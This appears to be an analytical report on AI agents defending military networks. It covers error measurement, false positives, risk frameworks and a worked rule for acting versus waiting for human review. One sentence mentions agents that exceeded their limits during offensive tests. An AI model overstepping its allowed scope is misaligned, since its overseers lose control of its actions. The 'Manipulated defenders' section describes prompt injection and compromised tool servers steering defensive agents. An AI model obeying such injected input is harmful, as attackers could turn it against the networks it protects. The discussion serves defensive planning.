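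AI's effect on serious mistakes is hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose analysts working without AI wrongly isolate an important server once in every 20 shifts, and the AI doubles that rate. The command would need about 470 shifts with AI and 470 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At three shifts a day, the trial would take more than ten months, during which the supplier might replace the model several times. Exercises with planted incidents would be quicker, although analysts may be more careful when they suspect a test.

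### False positives and wrong responses

Evidence on false positives in SOCs comes mostly from practitioners' own accounts. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 analysts. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms and that people had to check them by hand. This is good evidence of how analysts experience the problem, but the sample is far too small to estimate a false-positive rate for SOCs in general, let alone military ones.

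The study's most useful finding is that many of the alarms analysts dismissed as false were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected unusual activity that had a legitimate explanation. The backup on the logistics server is an example. The login did happen at two in the morning and the data did leave the server, so a more sensitive detector would raise the same alarm. Access to the backup schedule would help. An AI agent may therefore reduce false alarms more by looking up such facts than by having a better model of what attacks look like.

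A false positive becomes more harmful when software acts on it. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. The software routinely removed viruses without requiring approval for each removal, so it deleted or quarantined the file on many Windows XP computers. Those computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

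Public accounts of an AI agent causing a similar outage while defending a network are hard to find. That may be because few organisations let agents act alone yet, or because companies have little reason to announce that they disconnected their own servers. The agents that exceeded their limits in the summer of 2026 were doing offensive tests, so those incidents aren't examples of failures in network defence.

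### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest failure of defensive software so far came from a faulty update, not a decision by AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out the update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks. The sensor could not correctly process the threat-detection data in the update and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

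The Falcon sensor could do so much damage because customers trusted it to run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. They also trusted it to accept new detection data automatically, since defenders want protection against a new attack within minutes. An AI agent that defends a network needs similar trust. It may have less access to each machine than Falcon did, but if it can isolate any of them, a bad update could also affect thousands at once.

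CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The withdrawal did not repair most of those that had already crashed, because a computer that can't start properly can't reliably download a correction, and technicians had to repair many by hand. The Army's Project Griffin is planned to have an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. The outage is a reason to test that function on machines that have already lost their connection, including some that nobody can reach in person for several hours.

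A staged release would have limited the damage. If 1% of the 8.5 million devices had received the update an hour before the rest, about 85,000 might have crashed while engineers still had time to stop the rollout. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this kind of data after the outage. A military SOC could release a new agent or model in the same way, starting on office machines.

### Manipulated defenders

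Lohn and colleagues warned in 2023 that skilled attackers could alter the inputs to a defensive agent so that it made a decision of their choosing. They added that an agent is easier to steal and study if it runs on the machines it protects, while one in a separate data centre depends on communications that an attacker may be able to interfere with.

Dotterrer and colleagues regard prompt injection as the main unsolved security problem for language models. A model receives its instructions and the logs it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates commands from data. They cite a 2025 paper in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks and bypassed them with success rates above 90%.

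Those researchers adjusted their attacks to each defence over many attempts. An intruder on a military network would usually have fewer chances and learn less from each one, so 90% is not an estimate of how often a SOC's agent would fail. But if the agent used a model that anyone can rent, the intruder could practise on it elsewhere. The result is stronger as evidence against relying on a filter alone to protect an agent that can disconnect servers.

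Attackers can also manipulate an agent through its tools. Many agents reach their data and tools through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that an attacker who takes over one of these servers can influence every agent that uses it. On the logistics network, such an attacker could hide the backup schedule from the agent without altering the agent itself. There appears to be no public case of an enemy manipulating a military defensive agent, but a successful manipulation could easily look like an ordinary false positive.

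### The missing military figures

The Army probably already holds some of the missing figures. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that staff check the agents' work and retrain agents when necessary, so they are probably finding at least some mistakes. Dividing the mistakes found by the number of actions checked would give a first error rate, but the command has published neither number.

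The share of actions that operators undo in Project Griffin could provide a better, though still rough, measure of wrong responses. SC Media lists an automated audit trail among the project's requirements, so the system should record each use of the undo function. The share would be too low if operators overlooked mistakes, and too high if they reversed correct isolations because a unit urgently needed its server back. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that a newly established project office will run the pilot. That office could start counting undone actions from the first day.

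The Army would also need the same figures for analysts working without AI. If analysts wrongly isolate 2% of the healthy servers they investigate, an agent that wrongly isolates 1% is an improvement, but outsiders know neither percentage.

The Army has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of the attacks that Panoptic Junction missed would help an enemy choose what to try next, and even a false-positive rate could interest someone who wanted to provoke wrongful isolations. The Army could still give the full records to cleared auditors. It could also publish a yearly total of wrongful isolations, without naming the machines or the activity that triggered the isolations.

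## How benefit can be weighed against risk

A risk-benefit assessment compares the damage defenders avoid by acting sooner with the damage they cause by acting wrongly. Even if the Army published how often its AI agents isolate healthy servers, a commander would still have to decide how many such mistakes to accept for each intruder stopped sooner.

The benefit of automatic isolation is easy to overstate. If the alternative is a ten-minute check by an analyst, isolating the logistics server at once prevents only the theft or tampering that would have happened in those ten minutes. Later damage counts towards the benefit only if nobody would otherwise have responded, for example because the alert would have stayed unread until morning.

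| | The agent isolates at once | An analyst checks first | Nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login is an intruder's | The intruder loses access | The intruder has access until the check ends | The intruder has access until someone notices |
| The login is an administrator's | The unit loses its supply requests | The backup continues, unless the analyst makes a mistake | The backup continues |

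### What waiting costs

Attackers now use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs a group of AI agents against a target. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them, and that such an intrusion can go from first access to data theft in minutes. By contrast, deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour, says Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC wrote in July that attackers could now find flaws and scout targets in minutes rather than weeks.

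MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) counters that attacks ran without human control long before AI agents. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. The example supports fast responses but weakens the claim that only AI can provide them. A fixed playbook can block a worm's traffic as quickly as an agent can, so a commander should credit the agent only with what it adds to the playbook.

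The harm a delay causes also depends on the attack. If a worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, it will be on two machines after a ten-minute check and 64 after an hour-long one. A thief who needs five minutes to copy the unit's supply records will finish before either check ends. An intruder who is waiting for orders may do almost nothing in that hour.

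It is also hard to find out afterwards what harm a fast response prevented. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says that attackers get a clear signal when their tools work, while defence often has no clear state of success. If an agent isolates the logistics server in time, nobody learns what the intruder would have done next, whereas the whole unit notices if the agent isolates it by mistake.

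### The NCSC's five factors

Chismon opens NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker who fails may lose only time, but defenders act on live systems. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

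The NCSC has a method for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest actions first. Martin lists its five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* calls them potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which appear to be the same five. Neither account explains how to combine them into one rating.

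Taken in their ordinary sense, the factors separate two isolations that an agent would carry out with the same command.

| Factor | Isolating an office laptop | Isolating the logistics server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many people and systems it affects | One employee | Every unit that uses the server |
| Impact: how strongly it affects them | The employee works offline | Supply requests stop |
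| Criticality: how much their work matters | Usually little in the next hour | A great deal if troops need ammunition |
| Predictability: how well defenders know the effects | Well | Poorly, if nobody has recorded what depends on the server |
| Reversibility: how fully they can undo it | Almost fully | The connection returns, but the lost hours do not |

The lowest-risk tasks are often those in which the AI advises a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon suggests starting with summaries of threat intelligence. He also says defenders already protect live systems from their own mistakes by testing applications before launch and by copying data to a separate platform, where the SOC looks for attacks. An agent that misreads a log there has not yet changed anything on a live logistics server.

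All five factors describe the defensive action rather than the attack. Isolating the logistics server would therefore get the same rating whether the evidence was one odd login or confirmed theft of the unit's records. Likewise, a summary would rate as low-risk even if it persuaded an analyst to ignore an intruder. Chismon recognises that inaction can do harm, since he warns that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to match them. But that harm isn't one of the factors, so a commander has to estimate it separately.

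### Proving that an action is low risk

Chismon also doubts that defenders can yet prove an action is low-risk. ITPro reports that he wants research into proving this deterministically, meaning with certainty rather than as a probability. For example, he suggests using AI to analyse traffic logs and show that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or to take a program apart and establish every network call it could make.

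Suppose an agent plans to protect the logistics server by blocking every connection that doesn't appear in the last 30 days of logs. If a depot sends its stock count once every 90 days, those logs have only a one-in-three chance of including it. If they don't, the rule will block the next count. A longer log makes this less likely, but it still won't contain a connection that has never happened.

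Engineers could find the calls that the quarterly count will make by examining the program's code, even before the count first runs. A theorem published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953 implies that no method can find the exact list of calls for every possible program. For a particular program, engineers can sometimes find the exact list, or they can accept one that includes some calls the program never makes. The longer list avoids blocking the unit's requests but gives an intruder more calls to exploit.

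### Cyber Shield

The British government wants to automate cyber defence as well as summaries. In Cyber Shield, a planned national system, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily waiting for a person. The NCSC is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The published plans concern government networks and critical infrastructure and do not specifically mention military SOCs. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would work within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators.

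One planned function is to block known malicious web domains across the country. Blocking a domain is easy to reverse and has little impact on most users, but if an agent wrongly blocked a domain that hospitals used to order medicines, every hospital in the country would lose access to it at once. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in critical environments can be as disruptive as the attack.

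Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledges that the project faces "significant delivery challenges". Security companies told Computer Weekly that old systems would keep defence well below machine speed, and that many breaches come from weak passwords and poor configuration. These companies sell competing or complementary products, but Chismon also advises continuing to improve security in traditional ways. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not answered questions about when the project would move beyond a blueprint. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November the agency still expected AI defence to eventually become the best answer to AI attackers, but said such programmes would take time to mature.

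### NIST's frameworks

NIST issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation documents the benefits it expects from an AI system and the financial or other harm the system's errors could cause. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead and considers alternatives that don't use AI. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk.

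When an organisation weighs benefit against risk, it can count attacks stopped sooner as a benefit, so the assessment includes the harm of not acting. But the organisation usually assesses a system as a whole, and a good overall result can obscure a use that does more harm than good. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 incidents. It saves 5 units of damage in each of 990 office incidents and causes a net loss of 100 units in each of 10 incidents on logistics servers. Overall it saves 3,950 units, so the system looks worthwhile, but it would save 4,950 if it did not have permission to isolate logistics servers.

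NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions, from "govern" to "recover", also organise the Australian Signals Directorate's guide. The profile mainly lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, so a commander could use it to find gaps in a SOC but not to decide whether an agent should isolate a particular server.

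| Method | What the user assesses | Harm from a wrong action | Cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC's five factors | One type of defensive action | Covered in detail | Absent from the reported list |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A whole AI system and its setting | Covered | Can appear among the benefits, with no method for calculating it |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | An organisation's cybersecurity | Covered in general terms | Recognised through the threat from AI-enabled attacks |

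NSM-25, which President Trump rescinded, also required agencies to weigh benefits against risks for high-impact uses. Britain's JSP 936 bases its ratings on the likelihood and severity of harm. None of these documents contains a calculation that a commander could use for a single alert.

### How often an alert is right

Such a calculation starts with the chance that the alert is right. All the numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose a SOC's sensors record 100,000 events, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. As in the earlier example for Panoptic Junction, only about 8% of alerts are right.

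The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to intrusion detection in 1999. People often overlook how rare attacks are and assume that if a detector has a 0.1% false-positive rate, 99.9% of its alerts are correct.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Four quantities determine whether an agent should isolate a machine at once or wait for a reviewer:

- p is the chance that the alert is right.
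- D is the damage an intruder does during the review.
- F is the cost of isolating a healthy machine.
- r is the share of wrong isolations that the reviewer stops.

If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of a wrong isolation:

(1 − p)F

If it waits, a real intruder does damage D during the review, and the reviewer still lets some wrong isolations through:

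pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)F

Acting at once is better when its cost is lower. Subtracting the shared terms leaves:

pD > (1 − p)rF

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected harm that the review prevents.

Suppose wrongly isolating an office laptop does 1 unit of harm, and delaying isolation for review does 10 units if the attack is real. If the probability of a real attack is about 8%, waiting for review does 0.83 units of harm on average. A reviewer who stops every wrong isolation prevents 0.92 units on average, so review is slightly better. A reviewer who stops half of them prevents only 0.46 units, so the agent should act at once. Review and immediate action are equally good when the reviewer stops about 90% of wrong isolations. No published experiment shows what share of an agent's mistakes analysts in a military SOC would stop.

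This version of the rule assumes that the reviewer never refuses a correct isolation. If the reviewer instead refuses one in ten correct isolations, and an intruder left alone does 100 units of damage, the average damage in a real attack is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100, or 19 units. At the same p, the expected damage from waiting is about 1.6 units, and acting at once is better even if the reviewer stops every wrong isolation.

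The rule also leaves out the analysts' time. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts would take about 18 hours to review. The rule doesn't help with the tenth hostile event either, because the detector missed it and there is no alert to act on.

### The rule and the logistics server

Now suppose that wrongly isolating the logistics server does 20 units of harm, because deployed troops can't request supplies. If the delay still does 10 units of harm in a real attack and p is 8%, review is better as long as the reviewer stops at least about 5% of the wrong isolations, so it is worth waiting for an analyst even if they miss most of the agent's mistakes.

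The intruder may also do more damage on this server than on a laptop. If the delay causes 40 units of harm, the reviewer has to stop about 18% of wrong isolations to justify it.

Rearranging the rule gives the chance above which the agent should act without waiting:

p > rF / (D + rF)

| Machine | D | F | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold if the reviewer stops half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
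| Office laptop | 10 | 1 | 9% | 5% |
| Logistics server | 10 | 20 | 67% | 50% |
| Logistics server, more damaging attack | 40 | 20 | 33% | 20% |

One confidence threshold for the whole network would therefore be wrong for most of its machines. A 50% threshold would leave many attacked laptops waiting for review when acting at once would do less harm, yet it would be too low for the logistics server when a perfect reviewer is available. The agent can also raise p by collecting more evidence. If it connects the two o'clock login with the outgoing transfer and p rises to 60%, it should isolate the server at once if the reviewer stops only half of the mistakes, but wait for review if the reviewer is perfect.

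### When the costs are uncertain

Nobody knows D and F precisely. If D, the harm from delay, could be from 5 to 50 units and F, the harm from a wrong isolation, from 10 to 100, the threshold with a perfect reviewer could be from 17% to 95%. The calculation would then settle only cases outside that range.

But the rule depends only on the ratio of D to F, so a commander doesn't need to put a value on either. Staff could ask how many wrong isolations of this server the commander would accept to stop one real intruder ten minutes sooner. If the answer is two, D is twice F, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer is one-third. The answer will change with the unit's mission and as attackers improve, so it should have an expiry date. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes progress in the most advanced AI as changing the risk calculation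 for every organisation.

### When the same error hits many machines

The rule applies to one alert at a time, but many machines can run copies of the same agent. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly isolated in a given month. An average of ten machines are then wrongly isolated each month, and in most months the number is between 4 and 16. If there is instead a 1% chance each month of a bad update that makes the agents isolate all 1,000 machines, the average is still ten a month.

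Soldiers can work around ten missing servers but not 1,000. If all the isolations in a month overlap and their total harm grows with the square of the number of servers offline, the bad update does about 90 times as much harm on average as the independent errors. Even a year-long trial may not reveal the danger, because there is an 89% chance that a bad update with these odds won't occur in that time.

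### When the enemy chooses the alarms

An intrusion detector's past record gives a reasonable estimate of p only while attackers behave as they did before. An enemy who creates harmless activity that looks like an attack could raise false alerts from 100 to 1,000, which would reduce the chance that an alert is right from 8% to just under 1%.

For the office laptops, the rule would then strongly support review, even with a reviewer who stops only half of the wrong isolations. But reviewing 1,009 alerts at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, and intruders do more damage while the nine real alerts wait in the queue. If the longer wait raises D from 10 units to more than about 56, acting at once is again better than review by that reviewer, even though the agent would isolate 1,000 healthy laptops. Both choices help the enemy, because review gives intruders more time and acting at once takes healthy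 laptops out of use.

The enemy can also choose when to act. An average F of 20 units for the logistics server might combine many quiet nights with a few when a convoy depends on the server. A false alarm just before the convoy leaves would do far more harm than the average.

### When the decision-maker doesn't bear the harm

If the SOC decides when to isolate the logistics server, it may give little weight to the deployed unit's losses. If it counts a wrong isolation as 2 units of loss instead of 20, its threshold for isolating without review falls from 67% to 17%, assuming a perfect reviewer. At a p of 40%, the SOC would then isolate the server without review, although review is better for the force as a whole.

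The mission owner could make the opposite mistake by ignoring the danger to everyone else's machines. If they count only 2 units of damage from a delay instead of 10, the threshold rises to 91%. They would then insist on a review at a p of 80%, although acting at once is better overall. A sensible arrangement is for the mission owner to estimate F, the SOC to estimate D, and a commander responsible for both to set the threshold.

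Blame can distort the estimates too. Martin reports Chismon's view that some board members would think a botched defence about as bad as an attack if either took down the company's systems, but that they can phone and shout at only the defenders. A security team has a reason to exaggerate F if it expects to be blamed for outages, and to exaggerate D if its superiors punish only successful intrusions.

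### How caps and reversible actions change the answer

A command can reduce the harm caused by wrongly isolating a system. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that organisations should approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with clear owners and tested ways to undo them. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need human approval.

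Suppose that wrongly isolating the logistics server would normally cut it off from 02:04 until 05:30 and cause 20 units of harm. If harm grows steadily with time, a timer that reconnects the server after 15 minutes would reduce this to about 1.5 units. The agent could instead block the one outside address that is receiving the data. This might cause only 0.5 units of harm if the agent is wrong, but it would also prevent less damage, perhaps 7 of the 10 units, because the intruder could try another address.

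| Immediate action | Damage avoided in a real attack | Cost if the agent is wrong | Threshold with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server until a person reconnects it | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Isolate it for 15 minutes | 10 | 1.5 | 13% |
| Block one outside address | 7 | 0.5 | 7% |

If p is 8%, the agent should block the address immediately and leave the isolation to the analyst. The figures for the timer assume that the analyst finishes the review within 15 minutes. If the review takes longer, the intruder regains access and the benefit shrinks. The harm may also not grow steadily over time, since 15 minutes offline could cause the full 20 units of harm if the convoy's last request was due in that time.

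*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* groups together all changes that the AI can undo by itself, such as disabling an account. Isolating the logistics server would technically belong in this group, although reconnecting it doesn't restore the lost hours. The guide partly corrects for this by recommending a person's approval for any action with wide effects or no quick undo, however confident the AI sounds. It also suggests reviewing an agent's autonomy if people undo a certain number of its actions, such as two in a quarter. A military SOC would do better to use a rate, since two reversals in 1,000 actions are much less worrying than two in four.

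Caps matter most when the same error affects many machines. If no more than five machines can be offline at once, a bad update that would have isolated 1,000 machines can isolate only five. If harm grows with the square of the number offline, the cap reduces the harm from that update by a factor of 40,000. The cap hardly changes F for a single server, so the logistics server still needs its own threshold.

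A command can also improve the evidence. The NCSC's November advice includes placing "honeytokens", decoys that no legitimate user should touch. If a decoy caught the same nine attacks but raised only one false alert in 100,000 events, p would be 90%, high enough to isolate the logistics server at once even if a perfect reviewer were available. A fake password would be a better decoy than a fake file on the server. The file would raise an alert whenever the nightly backup copied it, whereas the backup program would copy the password but never try to log in with it.
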